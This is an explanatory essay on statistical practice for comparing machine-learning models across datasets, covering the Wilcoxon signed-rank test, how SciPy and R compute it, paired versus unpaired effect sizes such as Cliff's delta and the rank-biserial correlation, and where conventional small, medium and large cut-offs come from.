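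Ties are mostly a product of rounding. Demšar warns against rounding differences to one or two decimals because ties reduce the test's power, as his own table shows. With the AUCs rounded to two decimals, six of the 12 non-zero differences have a size of 0.01 and three have a size of 0.02. With zeros dropped, the exact p-value rises from 0.0073 to 0.011. With one decimal, B leads on only three datasets (cmc, primary tumor and rheum) and ties on the other 11, and the p-value is 0.25. Rerunning the test from a paper's printed table will therefore probably give a somewhat different p-value from the one in its text.

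Computers cause the opposite problem because they store most decimal fractions inexactly. Two differences that should both be 0.05 can come out unequal in the seventeenth decimal place, and the software then gives them different ranks. The manual of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has an example with four pairs in which this moves a one-sided p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625. The manual advises computing the differences first and rounding them before running the test. Rounding AUC differences to six or so decimals removes the error without creating ties that matter.

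### What SciPy and R do by default

In version 1.15, SciPy's function drops zeros and gives a two-sided p-value. It uses the exact distribution for up to 50 differences if none are tied or zero. If there are ties or zeros, it goes through every sign pattern for 13 or fewer differences and uses the normal approximation for more than 13.

The 14 datasets are just over that limit. The function should return a statistic of 6.5 and a p-value of 0.011 if it is given all 14 differences. If the researcher deletes the two zeros first, the function can go through all 4,096 sign patterns of the remaining 12 differences, and the p-value is 0.0073. The p-values differ because SciPy counts the zeros when it chooses the method, even though it then drops them.

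The gap is larger on the 100-question benchmark. Only six of the differences are nonzero, but SciPy still uses the normal approximation because there are more than 50 differences in total. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.014, less than half the exact value of 0.031. The manual suggests explicitly requesting a permutation test in such cases.

An earlier SciPy manual describes exact p-values for at most 25 differences without ties, and a still earlier one describes only the normal approximation. When one variant wins on every one of five datasets, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.043, but the exact value is 0.0625. Some published results with five datasets and a p-value just below 0.05 may come from using the approximation.

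The statistical language R changed its Wilcoxon test function in 2026. Until then, the function computed exact p-values only for fewer than 50 values without ties, according to the help text that Wolfgang (2021) quoted on R's mailing list in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*. It now also computes them for data with ties (R Project, 2026). Exact p-values follow Pratt's treatment of zeros from version 4.6.0, and approximate ones will do so from 4.7.0, according to R Core Team's current help page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*.

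On the 14 datasets, with B's scores entered first, R's statistic V is the sum of the positive ranks. Before version 4.6, V would be 71.5 and the p-value 0.012. This p-value is slightly higher than SciPy's because R applies a continuity correction, moving the statistic half a unit towards the mean to allow for fitting a smooth curve to whole-number steps. From 4.6 on, V is 91.5 and the p-value is 0.0078. A check log on CRAN, the archive of R packages, records the same kind of shift on other data, where the p-value goes from 0.05906 to 0.0625 and V is 0 both times. When five differences all have the same sign, the old approximation gives the first of these p-values and the exact count gives the second.

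R's handling of round-off is changing too. According to the R Project (2026), the development version now rounds to seven significant digits before ranking, so nearly equal differences count as ties, and it treats differences very close to zero as zeros. In June 2026, Dalgaard (2026) reported in *R 4.6.1 is released* that version 4.6.1 fixed a faulty formula in the function's optional refined approximation.

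None of this changes the conclusion about C4.5, but a p-value near 0.05 could fall above or below that threshold depending on the software. Readers can reproduce a p-value if the paper reports the software version, how it handled zero differences, and whether the p-value is exact or approximate.

### The t-test and the sign test on the same data

On the 14 datasets, the paired t-test gives a t of 0.0155/0.00545, or 2.85, and with 13 degrees of freedom the two-sided p-value is 0.014. The t-test agrees with the signed-rank test here, though its p-value is slightly higher.

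The sign test only counts wins, and its p-value for ten wins out of 12 is 0.039. Demšar prefers to split the two ties, which gives B 11 wins out of 14, and he reports this as significant at the 0.05 level. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.057, however, and B would need 12 wins for significance. His table of critical values is labeled "two-tailed", but its entries are those of a one-sided test. For example, it lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05, although the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. Researchers who take critical values from that table are using a threshold nearly twice as lenient as they think.

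The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, the signed-rank test uses its direction and rank, and the t-test uses its full value. Using more information gives a test more power when its assumptions hold. With large samples of normally distributed differences, the signed-rank test needs about 105 pairs to match the power of a t-test with 100, and the sign test needs about 157. Using ranks therefore loses little power even in the t-test's best case. The order reverses for differences that follow a Laplace distribution, which has much heavier tails. The signed-rank test then needs about 67 pairs to match a t-test with 100, and the sign test needs only 50.

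These figures are theoretical and apply to large samples. They don't show which case is closer to the differences between real learning algorithms on ten or so datasets.

### Demšar's simulation

Demšar investigated this with real data, using 40 datasets from the UCI repository and seven learning algorithms: three versions of C4.5, another decision-tree learner, two versions of naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour method. He measured the accuracy of each algorithm on each dataset by ten-fold cross-validation. For each pair of algorithms, he drew ten datasets at random 1,000 times and ran four tests on the ten accuracy differences each time. The tests were the signed-rank test, the sign test, the ordinary paired t-test and a t-test on relative differences, which divides each difference by the average of the two scores.

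He also imitated researchers who pick datasets that suit their method, by drawing each dataset with probability proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is one algorithm's lead on that dataset and k sets the strength of the bias. When k is 0, every dataset is equally likely to be drawn. When k is 15 and accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, a dataset where the favoured algorithm leads by 0.1 is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one where it trails by 0.1.

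The signed-rank test gave much lower average p-values than the t-tests and rejected the null hypothesis more often in almost all cases. The t-test on relative differences was slightly but consistently weaker than the ordinary t-test, and the sign test was much weaker than the others. In theory, the t-test should reject more often when the differences are normal. It rejected less often, and Demšar took this as a sign that differences between learning algorithms usually aren't normal. He prefers the signed-rank test except when there are many datasets or good reason to expect normal differences.

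Demšar also measured replicability, meaning how far the 1,000 repetitions agreed with one another. The signed-rank test was the most replicable by how little its p-values varied, but the least replicable by how often two repetitions reached the same decision at the 0.05 level. The second measure is lowest for a test that rejects half the time and high for one that almost never rejects, so a weak test can score well by missing nearly every real difference. Demšar attributes the signed-rank test's low score to its greater power, which kept its p-values closer to 0.05 than those of the other tests.

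The simulation measures how often each test rejects, but it cannot show that the extra rejections were correct. Nobody knows which null hypotheses are true for real algorithms and datasets, so the experiment cannot measure power or Type I error rate. Even with k at 0, the two algorithms may not be equally good. Demšar knowingly accepted this limitation. He argued that there is no single correct answer to score the tests against, because they make different assumptions about whether differences on separate datasets are comparable, and that results on artificial data would only reflect the assumptions he built into it.

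That argument is fair, but a test can also reject more often because the data violate its assumptions, and the signed-rank test assumes symmetric differences. If the accuracy differences were skewed, some of its extra rejections may reflect the skew rather than a general advantage for either algorithm. The replicability figures are also probably higher than researchers with entirely separate datasets would see, because two unbiased draws of ten from the same 40 datasets share 2.5 datasets on average.

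## Choosing an effect size that respects the pairing

The signed-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.008 on the 14 datasets, so chance is a poor explanation for B's lead. Whether the lead counts as large depends on the effect size used. Most papers would label the Cliff's delta of 0.107 negligible and the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation of 0.77 large. The two values differ because Cliff's delta ignores which scores come from the same dataset.

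### Effect sizes that ignore the pairs

Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (mean of B − mean of A) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which for two columns of equal length is the square root of their average variance. The standard deviations are 0.160 for A's scores and 0.159 for B's, so d is 0.0155/0.159, or 0.10. This means B's average is a tenth of a standard deviation above A's.

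Cliff's delta uses a count instead of averages. It compares every score in one group with every score in the other:

δ = (comparisons B wins − comparisons B loses) / (n_A × n_B)

Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, lay these comparisons out in a dominance matrix, a grid whose cells hold 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Their example compares six scores from an earlier time (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4) with five from a later one (2, 3, 3, 4, 4). The cells sum to 12 in favour of the later scores, and dividing by the 30 comparisons gives 0.40. One earlier score has no partner, which doesn't matter because the formula doesn't use pairing.

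For the C4.5 comparison, the grid has 14 × 14 = 196 cells. B's score is higher in 107 of them, lower in 86 and equal in 3, so delta is (107 − 86)/196, or 0.107.

The Vargha-Delaney A statistic expresses the same count as a probability. It is the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons, and it always equals (δ + 1)/2. Here it is 108.5/196, or 0.554, so a randomly drawn score from B would be higher than a randomly drawn score from A about 55 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

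These measures suit groups that have no natural matching. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* compares four classes of sentence pairs, and each item belongs to only one class, so it makes sense to compare every item in one class with every item in another. The study uses Cliff's delta with the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test for two separate groups.

### Effect sizes built from the paired differences

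Cohen's d has a paired form, d_z, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

d_z = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences = t / √n

On the 14 datasets, d_z is 0.0155/0.0204, or 0.76. The second formula gives d_z from a published paired t-test. Lakens (2013) takes this formula from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, and also warns that sample values of d tend to overestimate the true effect, especially in small samples. The usual correction, named after the statistician Larry Hedges, multiplies d_z by 1 − 3/(4(n − 1) − 1), which lowers 0.76 to 0.72.

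Cliff's delta also has a within-pair version. It compares B with A only on the same dataset:

within-pair δ = (datasets B wins − datasets B loses) / n

B wins ten and loses two, so the value is 8/14, or 0.57.

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation refines this count by weighting each win or loss by its rank:

r = (R+ − R−) / (R+ + R−)

The signed-rank test already gives both rank sums, so the rank-biserial correlation is simply (93 − 12)/105 = 0.77. The help page for R's `rank_biserial` function, citing a 2014 paper by Kerby, describes this value as the proportion of favourable signed ranks minus the proportion of unfavourable ones. On the 14 datasets those proportions are 89 and 11 percent. The same function also computes a version for independent groups, which is identical to Cliff's delta. A researcher who forgets to specify that the data are paired can therefore get 0.107 under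 the name "rank-biserial correlation".

Averaging B's gains over every pair of the 14 datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, gives 105 averages, of which 91 are positive, 10 are negative and 4 are zero. The 0.77 is also the share of positive averages minus the share of negative ones, (91 − 10)/105. The two calculations agree on any data if the ranks of zero gains are split evenly between the positive and negative rank sums.

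The online guide *Non Parametric Effect Sizes* converts the rank-biserial correlation r into a probability of superiority, (r + 1)/2, and then into odds. Here the probability is 0.886, or odds of 7.75 to 1. The 0.886 is B's share of the ranks, which is easy to confuse with the share of datasets B wins (ten of 14, or 71 percent).

Zeros affect this measure as they affect the test. According to the help page *Matched-pairs rank biserial correlation coefficient*, the R package rcompanion lets users choose how to handle zeros and drops them by default. On the 14 datasets, dropping them gives 65/78, or 0.83, Pratt's method gives 81/102, or 0.79, and splitting their ranks between the two sums gives 0.77. The choice matters far more on the 100-question benchmark, where B wins six and ties 94. Dropping the zeros there gives a rank-biserial correlation of 1, while splitting their ranks gives 0.12.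 The within-pair delta is 0.06. A paper that drops zeros should report how many there were.

Some papers instead divide the test's z by a square root. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a study of healthcare professionals who query databases in ordinary language, uses

r = z / √m

where m is the number of nonzero differences. For the C4.5 comparison, that is 2.55/√12, or 0.74. Keeping the zeros gives 2.54/√14, or 0.68, and some textbooks count every score instead of every pair, which gives 2.54/√28, or 0.48.

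Apart from these differences in counting, z/√n adds nothing to the rank-biserial correlation. When z comes from the ordinary formula without a correction for ties, z/√n equals the rank-biserial correlation multiplied by √(3(n + 1)/(2(2n + 1))). That factor is 0.88 for 14 pairs and approaches 0.87 as n grows. This makes z/√n slightly harder to interpret, because a variant that wins on all 14 datasets scores 0.88 instead of 1.

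### Why the answers differ on the same scores

The table collects the values for the 14 datasets, with the labels that researchers usually attach to them.

| Effect size | Uses the pairs | Value | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | no | 0.10 | negligible |
| Cliff's delta | no | 0.107 | negligible |
| Vargha-Delaney A | no | 0.554 | negligible |
| Cohen's d_z | yes | 0.76 | medium |
| Within-pair delta | yes | 0.57 | large |
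| Rank-biserial correlation | yes | 0.77 | large |
| z/√n | yes | 0.68 | large |

Of the 196 comparisons behind Cliff's delta, only 14 compare B with A on the same dataset. B wins ten of those and loses two. The other 182 compare B's score on one dataset with A's score on another, such as B on liver disorders (0.668) with A on wine (0.957). B wins 97 of these and loses 84. These results mostly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, such as wine being easier than liver disorders, which have nothing to do with tuning m.

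The dilution gets worse as a study grows. Suppose B beats A on every one of n datasets, but never by enough to overtake A's score on the next easiest dataset. B then wins n(n + 1)/2 of the comparisons and loses n(n − 1)/2, so Cliff's delta is 1/n. With 14 datasets that is 0.07, and with 100 it is 0.01, even though the evidence for B is stronger with 100.

Unpaired measures ignore which scores come from the same dataset. If B's scores on mushroom and lung cancer were swapped, B would fall from 1.000 to 0.583 on mushroom and rise by the same amount on lung cancer. Cliff's delta would still be 0.107 and Cohen's d would still be 0.10, because each column would contain the same numbers. The rank-biserial correlation would drop to 0.62 and d_z to 0.09.

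For the two versions of Cohen's d, the gap has a simple formula. If the two columns have equal standard deviations,

d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between A's and B's scores. On the 14 datasets ρ is 0.992, so d_z is nearly eight times d. When ρ is 0.5 the two are equal, and when it is lower d_z is the smaller one. Pairing therefore doesn't always enlarge an effect, but benchmark scores usually correlate strongly enough that it does.

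### Papers that pair the signed-rank test with Cliff's delta

Researchers, including those in software engineering, often report the signed-rank test, which depends on the pairs, alongside Cliff's delta, which ignores them. *Learning Software Bug Reports* (Long, Gong et al., 2025) reviews 204 studies that apply machine learning to bug reports and criticizes many for lacking statistical tests or effect sizes. It names the signed-rank test and Cliff's delta as tools that the studies sometimes use.

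Liu uses both in the study of rebalancing methods and states in a footnote that the delta compares all cross-pairs. Liu calls this form conservative because it can underestimate differences that are consistent in sign but vary in size across datasets. Rebalancing with SMOTE raised the average calibration error on all five datasets, yet its delta over the 100 pairs is only 0.27. On the five dataset averages, Cliff's delta is 0.20. This equals 1/n, the value Cliff's delta takes when the error rises on every dataset but never reaches the next dataset's original error. The within-pair delta on the same averages is 1.

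Understating an effect is conservative when a researcher wants to show that the effect is large, but not when the researcher wants to show that a loss is small, as Liu does elsewhere. The recalibrated SMOTE models had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.850 without rebalancing (p < 0.001, delta = −0.07), and Liu calls the loss negligible. That is probably right because AUC fell by only 0.002. The small delta is weaker evidence, since a much larger drop could have produced a similar delta if AUC differed enough across the five datasets.

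In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained 840 models to flag software changes that introduce security holes, using labels from several sources. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, and ran the signed-rank test on results matched by model, project and random seed. Models trained on manual labels of security fixes averaged 0.0466, and those trained on labels from a strict rule-based tool averaged 0.0434. The difference had a p-value of 0.003 and a Cliff's delta of 0.065, labeled "negligible".

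Much of the spread in these scores comes from differences between projects. For one method of tracing vulnerabilities to their origin, the average score was 0.0255 on the Linux kernel alone and 0.0457 on Linux and OpenSSL together, so the OpenSSL scores must be much higher. Cliff's delta compares Linux results with OpenSSL results, so the gap between projects is treated as noise. Tran and colleagues say they interpret delta together with the p-value and the raw scores, which reduces this problem. In any case, a gain of 0.003 is unimpressive when the models barely beat guessing.

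Ayyad and colleagues go further in their study of benchmark subsets, treating any negligible delta as no difference, whatever the p-value. Their caution is reasonable because their test suites overlap, which makes the p-values too optimistic. But an unpaired delta would not correct for the overlap, and it could hide consistent differences between variants because the suites range from very easy to very hard.

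It isn't clear which delta they used. They describe it as how often one method outperforms another "across all paired comparisons", which sounds like the within-pair version. They also report a delta of 1.000 for a method that won on all 1,000 suites, and the within-pair version must give 1 for that result. The ordinary version gives 1 only if the method's worst error is below its rival's best, which may also have been true. Unless such a paper includes the formula, a reader who sees "negligible" cannot tell whether the methods won about equally often or whether one won nearly every time by margins smaller than the differences between suites.

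A results table can also mix paired and unpaired effect sizes. *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* (2025) tested people who used both of the tools it compared. It reports the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation and a "common language" effect size based on Vargha and Delaney's definition, which it describes as more intuitive. That definition compares every participant's result with one tool against every participant's result with the other. For the C4.5 comparison, the two effect sizes would be 0.77 and 0.554, and a reader would reasonably wonder how both could describe the same data.

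### Whether pairing should change the size of an effect

Meissel and Yao make a serious argument for the unpaired measures. They accept that matched comparisons give more reliable statistical estimates but, following a 1996 paper by Dunlap and colleagues, see generally no justification for letting the matching change the size of the effect. A teaching method that raises test scores by five points does so whether researchers tested the same pupils twice or two separate classes. An effect size that depends on the design makes it hard to combine studies, and they note that researchers often fail to say whether they accounted for the pairing. They allow exceptions where the research question calls for them, such as in special education with few pupils.

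In an example from Lakens, two sets of scores average 7.7 and 8.7, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.82. Partial eta squared, the share of the relevant variation that the effect accounts for, is 0.26 if the scores come from different people and 0.71 if they come from the same people. Researchers who want effect sizes that generalise across designs regard the 0.71 as an overestimate, while those who care mainly about the statistical test regard it as the benefit of a better design. Lakens thinks that some questions in experimental psychology are about change within a person, and that measures that account for the correlation between paired scores summarise that change best.

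Lakens describes a version of d, called d_rm, that is meant to be comparable across designs. It multiplies d_z by √(2(1 − ρ)), which removes the effect of the correlation. On the 14 datasets, d_rm is 0.10, almost the same as the unpaired d.

Meissel and Yao's argument is strongest when the spread of scores describes a real population, such as the pupils in a school system, where a gain of half a standard deviation moves a typical pupil past many classmates. The spread across 14 datasets from a public repository reflects which datasets someone chose to include. Restricting the comparison to the seven datasets on which A scored above 0.88 lowers the mean gain from 0.0155 to 0.010. Yet Cohen's d rises from 0.10 to 0.27 and Cliff's delta from 0.107 to 0.24, so both labels change from negligible to small. The paired d_z also rises, from 0.76 to 0.96, but only because the differences on these datasets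 vary less.

The choice of effect size should depend on the research question. Cliff's delta measures how much two distributions of scores overlap, which is useful when people rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, for example. A user who sees one answer at a time would not notice an average gain of 0.1 amid the ordinary variation in quality, even if the new model were slightly better on every question. Cliff's delta would be small in this case, which is the appropriate result.

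When someone replaces model A with model B on a particular dataset, the dataset's difficulty stays the same, so the relevant question is how consistently B improves on A. A paired effect size measures this. Most comparisons of model variants across datasets are of this kind, so the rank-biserial correlation is the natural effect size to report with the signed-rank test. It uses the same ranks as the test and always points in the same direction.

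### How large the gain is in units of the score

One model can beat another consistently but by very little. Suppose B beats A by exactly 0.001 AUC on each of 12 datasets. The rank-biserial correlation is 1, the highest possible value, and the exact p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Both would be the same if the gain were 0.1 on every dataset. The standard deviation of the differences is zero in both cases, so d_z cannot be computed. If the gains varied slightly, d_z would be very large.

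Cliff's delta would be about 0.08 for the gains of 0.001, which is a more sensible value only by coincidence. Gains of 0.02 on all 12 datasets would also give 0.08 if the datasets' scores were 0.03 apart.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much different kinds of data leakage inflate AUC across 2,047 datasets. Using test data to decide when to stop training raised AUC by 0.008 on average, with a d_z of 0.46. Picking the best of several algorithms by their test scores raised it by 0.013, but with a d_z of only 0.27, because the inflation varied more from dataset to dataset. Ranking the two mistakes by d_z would put the less harmful one first. Roth warns that d_z can make small effects sound large and reports the AUC differences alongside it.

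The gain in natural units, meaning the units of the score itself, is therefore worth reporting first. For the C4.5 comparison there are three candidates:

| Measure of the gain | AUC |
|---|---|
| Median difference | 0.008 |
| Pseudomedian | 0.013 |
| Mean difference | 0.0155 |

The pseudomedian is the median of the 105 averages described above, in which each difference is averaged with every other one and with itself. It is the measure of centre that corresponds to the signed-rank test. Subtracting 0.013 from all 14 differences and rerunning the test gives rank sums of 52 and 53, which are almost equal. The median describes a typical dataset, and the mean suits a reader who cares about the total gain over many datasets. All three would be equal if the differences were symmetric.

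*PsyAgent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that imitate human personalities, reports a paired d_z and the mean difference in rating points along with its signed-rank tests. It also gives a bootstrap interval for the mean difference, which spans the middle 95 percent of the resampled means. The mean difference shows how many points the agents gained, and the interval shows how uncertain that figure is.

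Standardised measures like d_z may not be necessary. Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, point out that a repeated-measures difference can be standardised in several ways, and that a scientist must decide which suits the study, or whether to report a standardised effect size. When readers know what a 0.01 difference in AUC means in practice, the raw difference is more informative than a ratio.

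Natural units require commensurable differences, meaning that a gain of 0.02 matters about the same on every dataset. This is doubtful for AUC, which cannot exceed 1. B gained 0.021 on wine (0.957 to 0.978) and 0.033 on cmc (0.628 to 0.661). The gain on wine removed about half of the distance to a perfect score and the gain on cmc removed 9 percent, so by that standard B improved much more on wine.

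The relative differences from Demšar's simulation put the two datasets in the opposite order, with a gain of 2.2 percent on wine and 5.1 percent on cmc. Such rescaling can change the mean and the median, and also the rank-biserial correlation if it reorders the differences. The within-pair delta stays at 0.57 because it depends only on which variant won on each dataset.

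## Where the labels negligible, small, medium and large come from

The effect sizes for the C4.5 comparison ranged from negligible to large, depending on the measure. The cut-offs for these labels go back to one psychologist's judgement of effect sizes in behavioural research, and the most popular set for Cliff's delta uses an invalid conversion.

### Cohen's three values

Jacob Cohen intended the labels for planning experiments. To work out how many participants a study needs, a researcher has to guess the size of the effect in advance, and Cohen thought this was the hardest part of the calculation. He offered default values of d for researchers with no better estimate: 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large.

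Cohen explained how he defined small, medium and large effects in *A Power Primer* (1992). A careful observer should be able to see a medium effect with the naked eye. A small effect should be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large one should be as far above medium as small is below it. He said he had made these definitions subjectively and they had not changed since the 1977 edition of his handbook on statistical power.

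Cohen used girls' average heights as one illustration. He counted the difference between 15- and 16-year-olds, about half an inch, as small, and the difference between 14- and 18-year-olds, about an inch, as medium. He called his values for these labels arbitrary and recommended them only when a researcher had no better basis for an estimate.

Cohen gave single values of d for small, medium and large effects, and later users turned them into ranges. In Meissel and Yao's table, for example, each value is the lower edge of a range, and anything below 0.2 is negligible. By that table a d of 0.45 is small, although it is much closer to Cohen's medium (0.5) than to his small (0.2).

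The labels are inconsistent across effect-size measures. Cohen set the values for small, medium and large correlations at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.8 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.37, so the same data show a large effect by d and a medium effect by correlation. Cohen knew this, and said that "large" referred to the difference between the means.

### The conversion to Cliff's delta

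The usual cut-offs for Cliff's delta are 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474. They come from a method that uses the overlap between two distributions to convert Cohen's cut-offs for d into cut-offs for delta. Meissel and Yao credit the method to a 2006 conference paper by Romano and three co-authors on the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), a questionnaire for college students. Survey answers often come on short ordered scales, which suit Cliff's delta better than d.

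The bridge starts from two normal curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Cohen calculated the percentage of their combined area that the curves don't share:

non-overlap = (2Φ(d/2) − 1) / Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. At Cohen's three values of d, his table gives 14.7, 33.0 and 47.4 percent, and these became the cut-offs for Cliff's delta. The first even keeps a slip in the table, since the formula gives 14.76 percent, which rounds to 14.8.

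But Cliff's delta compares random draws from the two groups and doesn't measure their non-overlap. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so for the same two curves

δ = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1

The two formulas give different numbers.

| Cohen's d | Non-overlap | Cliff's delta | Vargha-Delaney A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.556 |
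| 0.5 (medium) | 0.330 | 0.276 | 0.638 |
| 0.8 (large) | 0.474 | 0.428 | 0.714 |

Delta can be 0 even when two sets of scores don't overlap at all, so Meissel and Yao are wrong to read a delta of 0.40 as 40 percent non-overlap. Suppose A scores 0.80 on every dataset, while B scores 0.70 on half of them and 0.90 on the other half. The two sets share no scores, but B wins exactly half of the cross-comparisons, so delta is 0.

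The mismatch also affects conversions from delta to d. Meissel and Yao's worked example compares teachers' ratings of pupils in two schools and gets a delta of 0.12. They use the bridge to convert this to a d of 0.16, then compare it with the d of 0.31 computed from the raw ratings. They attribute the whole gap to the ratings not being normally distributed. But the correct formula for normal distributions converts 0.12 to a d of 0.21, so about a third of the gap comes from the bridge.

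The values in the last column of the table, when rounded, match another published set of cut-offs. *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000) introduced the A statistic by extending an earlier measure designed for normal distributions. Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, suggests 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 as the lower edges of small, medium and large for A, which correspond to deltas of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42.

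The cut-offs of 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 are therefore stricter than Cohen's, since for normal data they correspond to a d of about 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90. A delta of 0.30 is small by these cut-offs but medium by the cut-offs for A, even though the two statistics carry the same information.

For the C4.5 comparison, A is just inside the negligible band. If B had won two of the 86 cross-comparisons it lost, A would be 0.564 and the effect would count as small.

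NSSE, the survey that prompted the conversion, later found Cohen's cut points inadequate for comparing institutions and proposed 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for d, based on its own data (NSSE, 2019). Converting these the same way would give cut-offs of 0.077, 0.213 and 0.33 for Cliff's delta, so a delta of 0.33 would be the start of the large band instead of the medium one.

### Rival bands for the rank-biserial correlation

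The rank-biserial correlation has no agreed bands. Some researchers use Cohen's values for correlations. In *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026) use 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, which they describe as revised Cohen's guidelines. Since the rank-biserial correlation for independent groups is identical to Cliff's delta, all the cut-offs can go in one table.

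| Cut-offs | Small from | Medium from | Large from | Label for 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's, for correlations | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | medium |
| Mignard and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | large |
| Cliff's delta, through non-overlap | 0.147 | 0.33 | 0.474 | small |
| Vargha-Delaney A, as a delta | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.42 | medium |

Mignard and colleagues studied 265,363 notebooks (files that mix code with notes and results) from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The notebooks that competitors selected to count for the final ranking scored higher than the others, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.135. This means that a selected notebook picked at random has a 57 percent chance of beating a random unselected one. The researchers call this effect small, but it would be negligible under the usual cut-offs for Cliff's delta.

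Those notebooks formed two separate groups, whereas models compared on the same datasets form matched pairs, and the matched-pairs version of the correlation tends to produce much larger values. When there are few datasets, any significant result must have a large correlation. With 14 datasets, the smaller rank sum can be at most 21 for a significant result, so the correlation is at least (84 − 21)/105, or 0.60. The minimum is 0.71 with ten datasets and 1 with six, and it falls below 0.5 only at 21 datasets. Any significant result on 20 datasets or fewer is therefore "large" by every set of cut-offs in the table, so the label adds no information beyond the p-value.

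Cohen aimed for a subjective average of effects in behavioural science, and NSSE used student surveys. None of these cut-offs came from differences between models on datasets. Other researchers have divided the published effects in one field into bands. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, lists several such sets for correlations in psychology, including 0.12, 0.24 and 0.41 from one survey of social psychology and 0.09, 0.18 and 0.26 from another source.

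Someone could do the same for machine learning by gathering the scores from a few hundred comparisons of model variants. This could usefully show, for example, that a rank-biserial correlation of 0.77 on 14 datasets is ordinary. But it would only show which effects are typical, so if a field published mostly tiny improvements, researchers would still label some of them large.

### The case for labels and the case against

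Cohen defended his conventions by arguing that all conventions are arbitrary and that one can only ask them not to be unreasonable. The 0.05 threshold for p-values is no better founded, but researchers find it convenient. The R package effectsize attaches labels automatically. In its documentation, *Automated Interpretation of Indices of Effect Size* similarly argues that statistical measures are abstract and take long experience to read, so rules of thumb can give newcomers a rough frame of reference.

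Labels also help when a study is so large that even tiny differences are statistically significant. Mignard and colleagues compared the performance of notebooks submitted before and after a competition's deadline. The p-value for the difference was about 10⁻³⁸, but the rank-biserial correlation was only −0.037. Calling that effect negligible keeps readers from mistaking the small p-value for an important difference. Readers used to rank-biserial correlations could judge this from the −0.037 alone, but many aren't used to them.

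The simplest objection to bands is that a tiny change can move a result into another category. A Cliff's delta of 0.146 is negligible and one of 0.148 is small, yet a few ties could account for the difference. effectsize's documentation warns that its thresholds could become rigid rules, as the 0.05 significance criterion did. Thresholds can also change as people copy them. The same documentation lists Cohen's values for a correlation as 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, but Cohen's own values are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50.

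A more serious objection is that the labels don't account for costs and benefits. Glass, McGaw and Smith, education researchers quoted in *Benchmarks*, wrote in 1981 that an effect size of 2.0 might be poor and one of 0.1 good, depending on what the intervention cost and achieved. Wuensch (2019), in *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*, gives the example of a trial of daily aspirin to prevent heart attacks. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034, far below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, but the researchers judged the benefit large enough to stop the trial and tell everyone on the placebo to start taking aspirin.

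The same d can also mean different things for pupils of different ages. *Benchmarks* reports from work by Hill and colleagues that American pupils' reading improves by a d of 0.97 between first and second grade, but by only 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. A programme that adds 0.10 would equal about five weeks of progress for a first-grader and more than a year of progress for an eleventh-grader. By Cohen's values, the effect would be less than small in both cases.

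Compute also matters when comparing models. Tuning m requires extra training runs, which take little compute for a small decision tree and a great deal for a network that takes a week to train. A rank-biserial correlation of 0.77 would be labeled "large" in both cases.

A label does little harm when the paper reports the effect size beside it and cites the source of the cut-offs. Without these, "large effect" is nearly useless, because a reader can't recover the value or the cut-offs. For matched pairs of models, there is little reason to use labels even alongside the number, because nobody has checked the bands against this kind of data.

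### Stating the smallest difference that matters

The alternative is to decide the smallest difference that would be worth having, in units of the score, and compare the result with it. Psychologists call this difference the smallest effect size of interest. A similar idea in medicine is the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest effect that patients notice as a benefit or harm.

*Benchmarks* advises against taking this value from Cohen's bands or from published findings, because neither measures practical importance. It recommends instead that researchers link the score to something people notice, ask a group of experts to agree on a value, or weigh the costs of a change against its benefits. For a model, the last method is often the easiest. If each extra point of accuracy saves a hospital a known number of repeat scans, the hospital can use the price of computing to work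 out how much tuning must improve accuracy to pay for itself.

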